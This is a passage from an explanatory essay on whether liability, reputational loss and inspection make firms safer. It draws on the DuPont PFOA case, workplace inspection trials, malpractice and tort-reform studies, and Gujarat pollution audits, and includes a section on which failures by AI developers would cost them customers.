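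Another reply is that lawsuits produce information. In 2022 the law professors Roy Shapira, who also co-wrote the DuPont study, and Assaf Jacob argued that negligence lawsuits are especially good at this, because to win, victims have to find out how the firm made its decisions, and the firm has to hand over documents. Journalists and regulators can then use this information. Ramakrishnan accepts that the argument has some force, and cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped to start car recalls. But he thinks it may be unfair to make injured people prove more for the public's benefit. He adds that victims would often look for evidence of carelessness even under strict liability, because it can bring them larger awards.

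DuPont's case supports Jacob and Shapira up to a point. Bilott's team worked through more than 690,000 internal documents, and he sent the important ones to the EPA. The press and the agency took up the story, and thousands of other victims sued. But this happened more than 15 years after the 1984 meeting. Most lawyers also wouldn't have sent the documents to the EPA, since companies often pay victims more to keep the evidence secret. Shapira and Zingales suggest taxing such settlements.

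Firms can also prepare for lawsuits by writing less down. DuPont's emails were so revealing partly because email was new, and its lawyers are unlikely to repeat the mistake. Courts can hold missing records against a firm. After DuPont's leading PFOA toxicologist destroyed his notes, the judge ruled that the jury could assume they would have hurt the company's case. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, have treated missing records as evidence that directors failed to monitor a critical risk. In 2025, however, the state's legislature made it harder for shareholders to obtain company documents. Court rulings like these also don't help much if the firm never tested for the danger, because there are no results to find.

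Legislatures can address hidden dangers more directly by penalising firms that fail to investigate or by protecting those that disclose what they find. Like all fines triggered by conduct, these penalties work only if someone discovers the offence, and they must be large enough to deter it. In 2005 DuPont paid the EPA $16.5 million for withholding information about PFOA for about two decades. In 1984 it had expected to earn $100 million to $200 million a year from the products that depended on the chemical, so the penalty equalled one or two months' expected profit.

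Suppose a legislature instead protected the firm's test report by barring victims of the invented product from using it in court. Their chance of winning under strict liability would stay at 20%, testing would cost the firm $7 million instead of $15 million, and the firm would test. People still injured by the redesigned product would usually get nothing, but the product would do only a fifth as much harm. The law is worthwhile if the firm acts on what it learns, but not if the firm would have tested anyway, because then it only makes it harder for victims to win compensation.

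The EPA's 1991 offer is the best evidence here that protection can get firms to disclose what they know, since companies responded with 11,000 reports. But outsiders began to learn about PFOA only a decade later, so the offer evidently didn't persuade DuPont to reveal everything it knew. The firms with the most to hide may be the least willing to accept such an offer, because reporting to the government doesn't stop their neighbours from suing.

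Courts can also order a firm to pay for research that it would rather not do itself. DuPont agreed to something like this when it settled the class action, and an independent panel of scientists then spent years studying its neighbours' health. In 2012, after people had been drinking PFOA for decades, the panel linked it to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. Shapira and Zingales would go further for chemicals that never break down, and make companies show that the chemicals are safe before using them. Someone would then have to check the evidence before any harm occurred, so this would no longer be liability.

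## When does a damaged reputation punish an unsafe firm?

A firm can lose customers over safety even if it never loses a lawsuit. Diners who suspect that a restaurant made them ill can eat somewhere else without having to convince a jury. The risk of losing business can lead a firm to take more care than it would if it faced only damages. The owner of the chemical plant takes only moderate care if it expects to pay $800 million after an explosion, but it takes high care if the explosion would also cost it $100 million in lost business.

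Losing customers adds nothing to a firm's punishment if damages would bankrupt it anyway. A firm may be worth $300 million largely because investors expect its customers to keep buying. If its victims take everything in damages, the shareholders lose those future profits whether or not the customers leave.

### The value of customers who come back

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would make a firm keep its promises if no court enforced them. They assumed that managers care only about money and that customers can't judge quality before they buy. They also assumed that customers talk to each other, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them by their next purchase.

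Take an invented tyre company that could save money for a year by secretly using cheap rubber. Let *s* be that one-time saving, *π* the yearly profit the company makes beyond what its owners could earn elsewhere, and *r* the interest rate. An honest company keeps earning *π* every year, and those future profits are worth *π*/*r* today. It therefore stays honest if

*π*/*r* > *s*

If a company earns $10 million a year and the interest rate is 10%, its future profits are worth $100 million, so it won't cheat to save $60 million. If it earned only $5 million a year, its future profits would be worth $50 million and it would cheat.

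Customers therefore have to pay more than good tyres cost to make. In a perfectly competitive market, rivals push the price down until *π* is zero, and then any saving from cheating is worth taking. Klein and Leffler show that under most conditions some higher price will keep firms honest. If the interest rate is 5%, for example, such a price exists as long as a cheating firm wouldn't increase its output by more than 20 times what it would otherwise sell. But Rasmusen and Perri point out that customers must know a firm's costs to tell whether its price is high enough.

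A high price attracts new companies, which may compete by spending on advertising and other things that lose their value if customers leave. Such spending works a little like a Texas driller's bond, because a firm that cheats forfeits it. Inspection can also help reputation work. If inspectors stop the tyre company from using the worst rubber, it can save less by cheating, so a smaller profit is enough to keep it honest.

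### When failure is rare

Drivers soon notice bad tyres, but passengers can fly with a careless airline for decades without noticing anything. Suppose an airline has the same $10 million profit and could save $2 million a year by skipping maintenance checks, which would raise its yearly chance of a crash from 0.1% to 0.5%. Even if a crash drove away every passenger for good, the extra risk would cost the airline only about $400,000 a year on average. So it skips the checks, which it would not do if passengers could see whether it did them.

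Passengers learn almost nothing from a clean record in this case. If they start out thinking the airline is equally likely to be careful or careless, ten years without a crash should raise their confidence that it is careful from 50% to 51%, and fifty years should raise it to 55%. A crash should raise their confidence that it is careless from 50% to 83%, but a careless airline crashes only once every 200 years on average.

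Real passengers seem to react less than this. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) examined fatal crashes of US airlines between 1960 and 1985. They found little or no loss of demand after crashes before the government deregulated the industry in 1978, and only weak signs of a loss afterwards. Some people had argued that the threat of losing passengers would discipline unsafe airlines, because airlines can't insure against it as they can against most of the direct costs of a crash. Airlines' share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the loss was quite small relative to the total social cost of the accident.

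Passengers may have kept flying because they trusted federal inspectors to ground dangerous airlines, and so could reasonably treat a crash as bad luck. The study is therefore a poor guide to what passengers would do if nobody inspected airlines. For a damaged reputation to punish a firm, its customers also need an alternative, and an airline that loses faith in Boeing has only one other large manufacturer to buy from.

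### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

If the tyre company's tyres burst, its own customers get hurt, but if its factory poisons a river, the tyres are as good as ever and a driver in another state has no selfish reason to change brands. Economists call people who trade with a firm second parties, and everyone else third parties. By Klein and Leffler's argument, a firm has a reason to protect its customers, but none to protect third parties unless its customers, lenders or staff care about them.

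The best test of this distinction comes from British finance. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied penalties that the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange imposed between 2001 and January 2011. These authorities normally announced the offence and the penalty together, and only once they had finished a case. This makes the effect on a share price easier to measure than in the United States, where news of a case usually comes out in stages over several years. Private lawsuits by investors were also almost unknown in Britain, so shareholders had little reason to expect the firm to pay damages on top of the penalty.

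Armour and colleagues started with 341 cases and removed those that involved individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked to the press, or coincided with other news. For each of the remaining 40, they compared the firm's share price over three days with the price they would have expected from movements in the wider market. They then subtracted the fine and any compensation from the shortfall and treated the rest as lost reputation. The table gives averages as a percentage of the firm's market value.

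| Who was wronged | Cases | Change in share price | Fine | Compensation | Change left after payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | −2.31% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0 | +0.43% |
| All | 40 | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | −1.41% |

Firms that wronged their customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable financial products, lost over seven times as much in reputation as they paid in fines and compensation. Those that wronged third parties, for example by failing to guard against money laundering, had no measurable loss of reputation, although their fines were larger on average. Their share prices rose slightly, but the rises could easily be due to chance.

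The fall could instead reflect the profits a firm gives up when it has to stop a lucrative practice. Armour and colleagues checked this by separating offences that clearly raised profits from those that didn't, such as failing to protect customers' confidential information, and found no significant difference in the losses. But they had only forty cases, all of which concerned breaches of financial rules rather than physical danger. They also cite a study by Haslem, Hutton and Smith that covered a much broader set of corporate lawsuits and found smaller reputational losses. In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues argue that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties, because the market doesn't penalise those wrongs itself.

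The evidence on pollution, which mostly harms third parties, is similar. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies lose market value when news of a violation comes out, but that the loss is about as large as the legal penalties. The study's figures given here come from a summary by the asset manager Mirova. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. In the 148 cases with data on penalties, fines or damages averaged $13.2 million and clean-up or compliance costs averaged $93.6 million. Excluding cases that the press first reported when they were settled, about a fifth of the loss in share value could be attributed to reputation, and that fifth was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For fraud, whose victims usually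 trade with the firm, the same researchers had attributed over 90% of the penalty to lost reputation.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. With more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average. Investors therefore seem to be reacting to the legal costs they expect a polluting company to face. If a government abolished fines and lawsuits for pollution and relied on reputation instead, most of the fall in share price would probably disappear too. Reputation alone offered DuPont's neighbours little protection, because the people drinking PFOA in West Virginia were a tiny share of the people buying Teflon pans.

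### Data breaches

Hackers who steal a company's records usually harm its customers, so a breach ought to damage its reputation. Researchers have measured the damage many times and disagree about how large it is. In a study that Business Standard described in 2018, breached companies lost about 1 percent of their market value on average. Their sales growth also fell by more than 3 percent on average, and by more than 5 percent in retail.

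Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, found a similar average fall of 0.89% for incidents of all kinds from 2012 to 2022, but concluded that it could be due to chance. Attacks tend to hit similar firms, whose share prices tend to move together, so a hundred incidents provide less information than a hundred unrelated events. The fall looked highly significant until they corrected for this and for the extra volatility that incidents cause. Data breaches still stood out, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, and health-sector firms lost 5.2%. Ransomware, which mainly stops a firm from operating, had no detectable effect on share prices. This fits the idea that investors react most when customers are the victims.

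It is less clear how long the damage lasts. ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) reports a significant and sustained effect on share prices after 176 incidents that each affected at least 10,000 people. ISS-Corporate sells advice to companies, so it isn't a disinterested source. Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* examines a breach in the hotel industry that exposed more than 380 million customer records. The company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. Molitor suggests that customers may not pay much attention to privacy.

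Share prices may also be a poor measure of the damage. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) matched 338 attacked companies with similar companies in the same industries, and followed their accounts for a year before and after each attack. The attacked companies spent more, owed more and earned less. They borrowed and invested to repair and upgrade their systems after data breaches, and lost earnings after ransomware attacks because their operations were disrupted.

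These costs give a company a reason to protect its computers, but much of the money goes on repairs, which the company would have to pay for even if it lost no customers. A factory that poisons a river may not have such repair costs, because the damage may not be to its own property.

### What one press release was worth

Publicity can make firms safer if it reaches people the firms depend on. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers that broke its rules. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, the policy covered violations with fines of at least $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications.

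Because of the threshold, OSHA issued a press release about an employer facing a fine of $41,000 but not about one facing $39,000, although their violations were probably about equally bad. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this natural experiment to measure how the releases affected other workplaces. After a release, other employers complied much better with the rules and their workers suffered fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

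The evidence suggests that employers feared their workers might respond to bad publicity in ways that cost the firm money. Workers trade with a firm, as customers do, and are also the people its unsafe machines injure, so reputation ought to work well in this case. Johnson's results might not hold everywhere, since the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect of press releases.

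OSHA could publish violations only because its inspectors had gone into workplaces and found them, so the figure of 210 doesn't show that publicity can replace inspectors. The study is good evidence that an agency can get more safety out of each inspection by publishing what it finds, which might let it inspect less often. It also shows that reputational penalties depend on a source of facts. In the British financial cases, investors likewise learned of the misconduct from a regulator that had investigated it.

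Accidents also reveal hidden dangers, but only after people have been hurt. Journalists and employees can reveal them earlier, though neither did so at DuPont for decades.

### Which AI failures would cost a developer its customers?

An AI developer's customers include chatbot subscribers and businesses that build its models into their own products. Some failures hurt them directly, such as false answers, leaked conversations, or an AI agent that deletes a company's files. Many customers use a model every day and can compare it with a rival's, so they should notice bad answers about as quickly as drivers notice bad tyres. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to fix such problems, even without inspection. The risk of a leak is harder for customers to judge in advance, and if they react to one as hotel guests reacted to the theft of their records, the damage to revenue may be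 short-lived.

Other failures hurt people who have never dealt with the developer. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login or attack a hospital, the criminal is the customer and the victim is a third party. The system has worked well for the person who paid for it, and other customers have lost nothing.

Competition may even make developers less careful about these dangers. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse requests that might help someone break into a computer. Some of those requests come from security staff testing their own employer's systems, and they may switch to a rival that refuses less often. The developer then loses honest customers because it tried to protect strangers.

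Customers might still leave after a catastrophe, either in disgust or because they were among the victims. It would be impossible to miss, and the 1% or 2% losses in the breach and pollution studies are a poor guide to how large the reaction would be. But catastrophes, like airline crashes, are rare, so several years without one are weak evidence that a developer is careful, especially if its models are becoming more capable and the earlier ones couldn't have caused a catastrophe.

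A race between developers weakens the incentive further, because a firm that may lose its customers anyway has less to lose by cheating. Suppose a developer earns $10 million next year, and in each later year there is a 40% chance that a rival's better model takes all its customers for good. At an interest rate of 10%, its future profits are worth $20 million, compared with $100 million without that risk. It would cheat to save $60 million, unlike the tyre company with the same yearly profit.

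Customers may also blame the whole industry. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, every firm in the industry shares the loss of sales. A developer whose downloadable model helps with an untraceable attack would share the resulting distrust of AI with its competitors. American utilities had a similar problem after Three Mile Island and responded by inspecting each other's nuclear plants.

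Employees and investors may be more useful than customers for punishing an unsafe developer. Staff often know which safety tests a developer skipped, and skilled researchers who object can take their knowledge to a competitor. Johnson's results suggest that employers respond to what their workers might do. But the workers in that study were protecting themselves, whereas an AI researcher who resigns over the risk of a pandemic is mostly protecting strangers, and may give up valuable shares by leaving. Investors have a financial reason to care about harm to third parties only if they expect it to lead to damages, fines or stricter regulation for the developer. A damaged reputation therefore matters to them mostly as a sign of possible legal penalties, as it seems to in the pollution cases.

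It would be hard to tell from user numbers whether an incident had driven users away from a developer. A company whose user base would otherwise have doubled in a year could lose a tenth of its users over an incident and still report growth of 80%. Share prices are a similarly weak measure for a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet, because AI models are only part of its business. Armour and colleagues found that larger firms lost a smaller share of their value. A better test would compare customers who heard about an incident with similar customers who didn't, or follow business contracts as they came up for renewal.

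A business that wanted to avoid careless developers would also have to find out which ones they were before anything went wrong. Illinois's mandatory audits could supply some of that information from 2028, but only if developers don't redact the parts that would drive customers away.

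## How much safer have liability and inspection made firms?

A government can measure the effect of inspection by choosing some firms at random, inspecting them and comparing them with the rest. Regulators in the United States and India have done roughly this. Lawsuits aren't assigned at random, so studies of liability mostly rely on differences in the law between places or over time. Some have found large effects, as with drillers' bonds in Texas and fuel-tank insurance in Michigan. The ruling that protected parent companies from clean-up costs had a smaller effect, and studies of ordinary lawsuits have mostly found small effects or none.

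### Injuries at work

American workers who get hurt on the job usually can't sue their employer. Instead, they claim workers' compensation, which is insurance that pays whether or not anyone was careless. It resembles strict liability, except that the law sets the payments and the employer pays mainly through its premiums.

According to the Cato Institute's *Abolishing OSHA*, states adopted workers' compensation partly because negligence suits had failed to prevent injuries and had left too many workers with nothing. The economic historian Price Fishback found that a few victims and their families received substantial sums under negligence law, but far more received nothing. After the switch, the share of payroll that went to accident victims rose by 75% to 200%, according to *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*.

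*Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1989) combines a 1982 household survey with federal figures on deaths at work. It estimates that without workers' compensation, the rate of fatal accidents would be over 20% higher. Higher premiums seem to have given employers a stronger reason to prevent accidents, and this appears to have outweighed any loss of care among workers who expected generous benefits if they were hurt.

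That is a large effect, but the survey covers a single year. Places with generous benefits may also differ in other ways that affect safety, such as union strength. Every state had workers' compensation in 1982, so Viscusi and Moore couldn't observe the situation their estimate describes.

Employers can also cut their premiums without making anyone safer, by telling the insurer that their workers' jobs are less dangerous than they are. In *The Wages of Irregular Tasks*, Makowsky and Bacon (2023) used accident investigations to identify deaths during tasks outside a worker's official duties. When legislators raised benefits, and so premiums, employers paid workers more for bearing the risk of such deaths. Makowsky and Bacon take this as evidence that premium evasion is widespread.

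Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency hadn't chosen. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of workers' compensation claims by 26%. Levine told Congress that there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They counted injuries from insurance claims rather than employers' injury logs because inspectors often make employers keep better logs, which can make it look as if an inspection caused injuries.

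The main weakness is that the researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its sample, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. The US Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence as moderate, although it notes that injuries followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections.

The savings cast doubt on the theory that a firm which pays for accidents will find its own dangers. Claims at these firms averaged about $25,000 a year, so a 26% fall was worth about $6,600 a year. Levine estimates that, including indirect costs such as lost production, each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. The figures for indirect costs come from a survey of business executives, so the total is very rough. The study found no loss of sales, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule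 out a fall of 8%. If the estimated savings are roughly right, these employers had been overlooking precautions that would have paid for themselves. Alternatively, small firms, which had 34 employees on average in this study, may gain little from preventing injuries because their insurers keep much of the saving.

The same three researchers later studied a larger federal programme that used a genuine lottery to choose workplaces for inspection. It covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, most of them with two to four times the average injury rate. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, serious injuries fell by 3% at workplaces that OSHA chose for inspection and by 4% at those it actually inspected. That is 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection over about four years. The researchers had committed to this method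 in advance, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel report a higher figure of 2.4 serious injuries prevented per inspection over five years, a fall of 9%. The longer period explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that OSHA went on to inspect 24% of the lottery's losers within three years, and the lower figure is not adjusted for this. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so it spent between $1,400 and $4,300 per serious injury prevented, not counting whatever employers spent on repairs. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most.

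Neither study measures how the threat of inspection affects injuries. If every employer in the lottery put guards on its saws because an inspector might come, injuries would fall equally in both groups and the trial would show no benefit. The studies also don't show what inspection would achieve without liability, since the inspected firms were already paying for workers' compensation.

Some economists doubt that inspection makes workplaces much safer. Kniesner and Leeth found little evidence that OSHA had reduced accidents, and Levine lists three older studies that found no effect. Kniesner and Leeth also note that employers pay an estimated $210 billion a year in extra wages for dangerous work, compared with $132 million in fines. Those wages give employers a much stronger financial incentive to make work safer than fines do, at least where workers know the risks. But an inspector can make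 a workplace safer by pointing out a hazard the employer hadn't noticed, which would explain why inspections seem to reduce injuries even though fines are small.

### Medical malpractice

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether patients do better where doctors face more liability, as they should if the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful. Most of the studies found no such link. The review found no evidence that liability reduced avoidable hospitalizations or readmissions. Of 12 studies that used other measures, such as patient satisfaction and safety indicators, seven found no link and five found one in some of their analyses.

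An editorial in the same journal, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objects that the review combined studies of legal changes, some of them subtle, with studies of claims and insurance premiums, which may have hidden real effects. The editorial adds that doctors tend to have an incomplete understanding of the law and don't respond to actual differences in their exposure to liability. This makes the review a poor guide to the effects of a dramatic change in liability, but doctors' limited response also helps explain why small changes do so little.

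The standards courts demand may matter more than the damages they award. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found some evidence that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, but no evidence that it got worse when states capped damages.

Malpractice law also often fails to make careless doctors pay. According to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*, medical injuries are common but few lead to a paid claim, and many patients with invalid claims receive money. A doctor may therefore see a lawsuit as bad luck that extra care would do little to prevent.

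Doctors respond to liability, but not always by treating patients more safely. Among Medicare patients with shoulder conditions, surgery was more common in states where doctors faced less liability, according to *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability*. The 2026 review *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* describes a survey of 282 doctors who had recently faced claims. About 36% said they ordered more tests, and 22% said they avoided certain patients, which protects the doctor from a lawsuit but doesn't make the patient safer.

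### Accidental deaths after tort reform

Many American states have passed tort reforms, laws that limit lawsuits or the damages victims can collect. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, compared states from 1981 to 2000 and estimated that the reforms led to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths in total, excluding deaths on the roads. If liability prevents accidents, weakening it should have increased deaths.

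Lower liability costs may make medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper and easier to get. Many of the companies and professionals that people sue, including doctors and drug makers, provide products or services that reduce risk. People may also take more care if they expect less compensation for an injury.

The total depends heavily on how Rubin and Shepherd allowed for other changes in each state. If deaths were already falling faster in one state than elsewhere, its reforms would look more effective than they were. The last column of the table gives their estimates after allowing each state to follow its own trend.

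| Reform | Change in deaths, main estimate | Change after allowing for state trends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering and similar losses | −3.5% | −2.2% |
| Higher standard of evidence for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Limits on interest for the time before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Damages reduced by the victim's own insurance payments | +4.7% | +3.6% |
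| Courts allowed to hear about those payments | +2.4% | −1.2% |

With state trends included, the only one of these changes that is statistically significant at the usual level is an increase in deaths from the reform that lets injurers pay less, or even nothing, when the victim has insurance. Rubin and Shepherd regard their results as robust, and they found little sign that deaths had begun to fall just before the reforms. But the estimate of 24,000 lives comes from the main column of results, and most of the evidence for it disappears once state trends are included.

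Accidental deaths are also an imprecise measure of how safely firms act. Falls made up 22% of the deaths, poisonings 17% and drownings 10%, and in many of those cases there would have been no firm to sue.

For road deaths, however, Rubin and Shepherd (2006) estimated in *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* that reforms from 1980 to 2000 led to about 7,500 more deaths. They estimated that the higher standard of evidence for punitive damages increased road deaths, although in their main estimate it decreased deaths from other accidents. Reducing damages by the victim's insurance payments had the opposite effect in each case. Different kinds of accident might really respond differently, but these reversals also make it more likely that some of the estimates reflect something other than the reforms.

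Even a fall in deaths after a tort reform can be evidence that liability works. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault, so a careless firm may be able to leave a richer one to pay. In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012) found that accidental deaths fell after states reformed this rule. They think this may be because the reforms led potential injurers to take more care. Rubin and Shepherd had found no significant effect from the same kind of reform.

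### Products that never reach the market

Liability can also change which products companies make. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American producer of jaw implants. The implants failed, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Because Vitek could not pay damages, many patients sued DuPont, which could pay and had supplied one of the materials.

DuPont and other large suppliers sold only a small share of their materials to implant makers, and many decided that the business wasn't worth the risk of lawsuits. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patenting of other implants, such as heart valves and replacement joints, fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants,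 and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year at least. The study's main weakness as evidence about safety is that they didn't measure how many injuries the missing implants would have caused. Some of those implants might have failed as Vitek's did, and others might have saved lives.

Liability can also encourage research. Galasso and Luo describe two earlier studies. Viscusi and Moore found that large firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. Galasso and Luo's own study found fewer new patents for medical devices in states that reduced doctors' exposure to lawsuits. A company that may have to pay for injuries has a reason to invent safer products, though it may leave the market instead.

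*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major set of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the same type as the one in the lawsuits. One reason may be that victims' lawyers can use a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. Applications recovered after the lawsuits ended, and other types of device were unaffected.

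Devices that came out during or after the lawsuits also seem to have been safer. For these devices, Galasso and Luo found fewer reports of injuries and deaths, and a smaller share of all reported problems involved injury or death. But they had no data on how many patients used each device, so they couldn't calculate the chance that a device would hurt someone.

The study also shows how much lawsuits can depend on a regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally publishes reports of problems with medical devices. But from 1999 to 2019, it let the makers of some devices send summaries to a database that the public couldn't see, which eventually held 5.8 million reports. Public reports made a lawsuit more likely, but hidden ones did not. Lawyers search the public database for cases, so some of the deterrence that seems to come from the courts depends on information that the FDA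 collects and publishes.

### When the firm chooses its inspector

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must hire a private auditor every year. A court introduced the system in 1996 because state inspections seemed to be failing. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator, which can close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. But the factory picks and pays the auditor. Some factories could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than measuring the pollution properly would usually have cost.

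In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test new auditing rules. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to hire third-party auditors and randomly put half under the new rules. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers secretly repeated a fifth of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

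Under the old rules, auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the legal limit, but independent measurements showed that only 56% were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution under the new ones, so hiring more honest auditors can't alone explain the improvement.

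The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the normal spread in readings. The dirtiest factories cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when they began to pay auditors for accuracy, which suggests that pay made a difference, but that comparison isn't experimental. The results might also differ in a country where the regulator rarely punishes anyone. Still, the study is unusually strong evidence that auditors can fail badly when the firms they check can replace them, and that better incentives can fix much of the problem.

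### How the effects compare

| Study | What changed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Moore | Workers' compensation removed (hypothetical) | Over 20% more deaths at work |
| Mello and colleagues | More malpractice liability | Usually no effect on quality of care |
| Rubin and Shepherd | Tort reforms | From 5% fewer to 5% more accidental deaths, depending on the reform |
| Levine and colleagues | One inspection in California | 9.4% fewer injuries |
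| Johnson and colleagues | One federal inspection | 9% fewer serious injuries (4% in the original analysis) |
| Duflo and colleagues | Better incentives for auditors | 80% fewer false reports, and pollution down by 0.21 standard deviations |

These figures don't show whether liability or inspection works better. Viscusi and Moore estimated what would happen if an entire compensation system disappeared, while the workplace trials measured the effect of one more inspection in a system that already had thousands. Likewise, most studies of tort reform measure the effect of reducing liability, not removing it, since a state that caps damages for pain and suffering still lets victims sue. The evidence on inspection is more reliable because random selection makes it easier to rule out other explanations.

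Liability seems to work best when harm is frequent and easy to trace, and when the amount a firm pays for it depends on how careful the firm is. A fall from scaffolding clearly happened at work, and an insurer that sees thousands of such claims can charge dangerous industries more. Leaking fuel tanks and unplugged oil wells are similar. Medical injuries are frequent too, but patients often can't tell whether the doctor or the disease was responsible. Food poisoning is even harder to trace, and there is little evidence that lawsuits prevent it.

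Liability and inspection usually come together, so it is hard to know how well liability would work without inspectors. Kahn (1994), in *Regulation and Simple Arithmetic*, points out that American product liability expanded at about the same time as federal safety regulation, in the late 1960s and 1970s. Studies that compared industries before and after therefore often credited regulation with the effects of both. Kahn argues that fear of lawsuits would have made manufacturers take most of the precautions that regulators required. If so, removing some safety rules would change little as long as people could still sue. He still thinks regulation is worth having, because it provides technical expertise and can prevent injuries more cheaply than lawsuits do.

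The studies of liability mostly measured its effect on firms that were also subject to inspection. Texas had a regulator policing its wells, Michigan inspected its fuel tanks, and OSHA was already visiting workplaces in 1982. Without inspectors, liability might have had a larger effect, because firms would have had more dangers left to fix, or a smaller one, because nobody would have collected the evidence that victims needed. American factories before workers' compensation may have come closer to relying on liability alone, but so few injured workers received much money that these factories offer little evidence of what stronger liability could do.

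### Disasters that have never happened

None of these methods can measure how well liability or inspection prevents very rare disasters. Suppose each firm in an industry has a 0.1% chance of a disaster each year, and stronger liability would cut this to 0.05%. A study would need about 47,000 years of operation under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take more than 9,000 years with five firms under each.

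If a disaster has never happened, the number of cases is zero under every rule, so researchers can learn very little from it. Five firms that each operate for ten years without a disaster could still have a yearly risk of almost 6% each, at the usual 95% confidence level. Their clean record can't show whether liability or luck prevented a disaster.

Researchers can study smaller accidents instead, but these often have different causes from major ones. A refinery can cut its injury rate by making workers wear helmets and clearing up spills, while a relief valve that nobody has tested continues to corrode. The inspection trials have the same limitation. They show that inspectors can prevent ordinary injuries, many of which come from familiar hazards such as unguarded machines, but not that inspectors would notice an unusual fault that could destroy a plant. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant,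 several groups of inspectors missed such a fault for years.

Liability may also be less effective at preventing disasters than smaller accidents, because a firm that can pay for a broken arm may be unable to pay the damages from a catastrophe. Case studies of disasters can show how a firm weighed the risk beforehand, but they leave out the firms that took enough care to avoid one.

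## Why did BP, Boeing and PG&E fail when failure was so expensive?

BP, Boeing and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity to much of California, each lost more than a billion dollars through one disaster. They therefore knew what an accident could cost, yet each had another serious failure within about eight years. These three companies saved far less than their failures cost them, whereas DuPont's executives could have concluded that polluting made money.

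### Texas City

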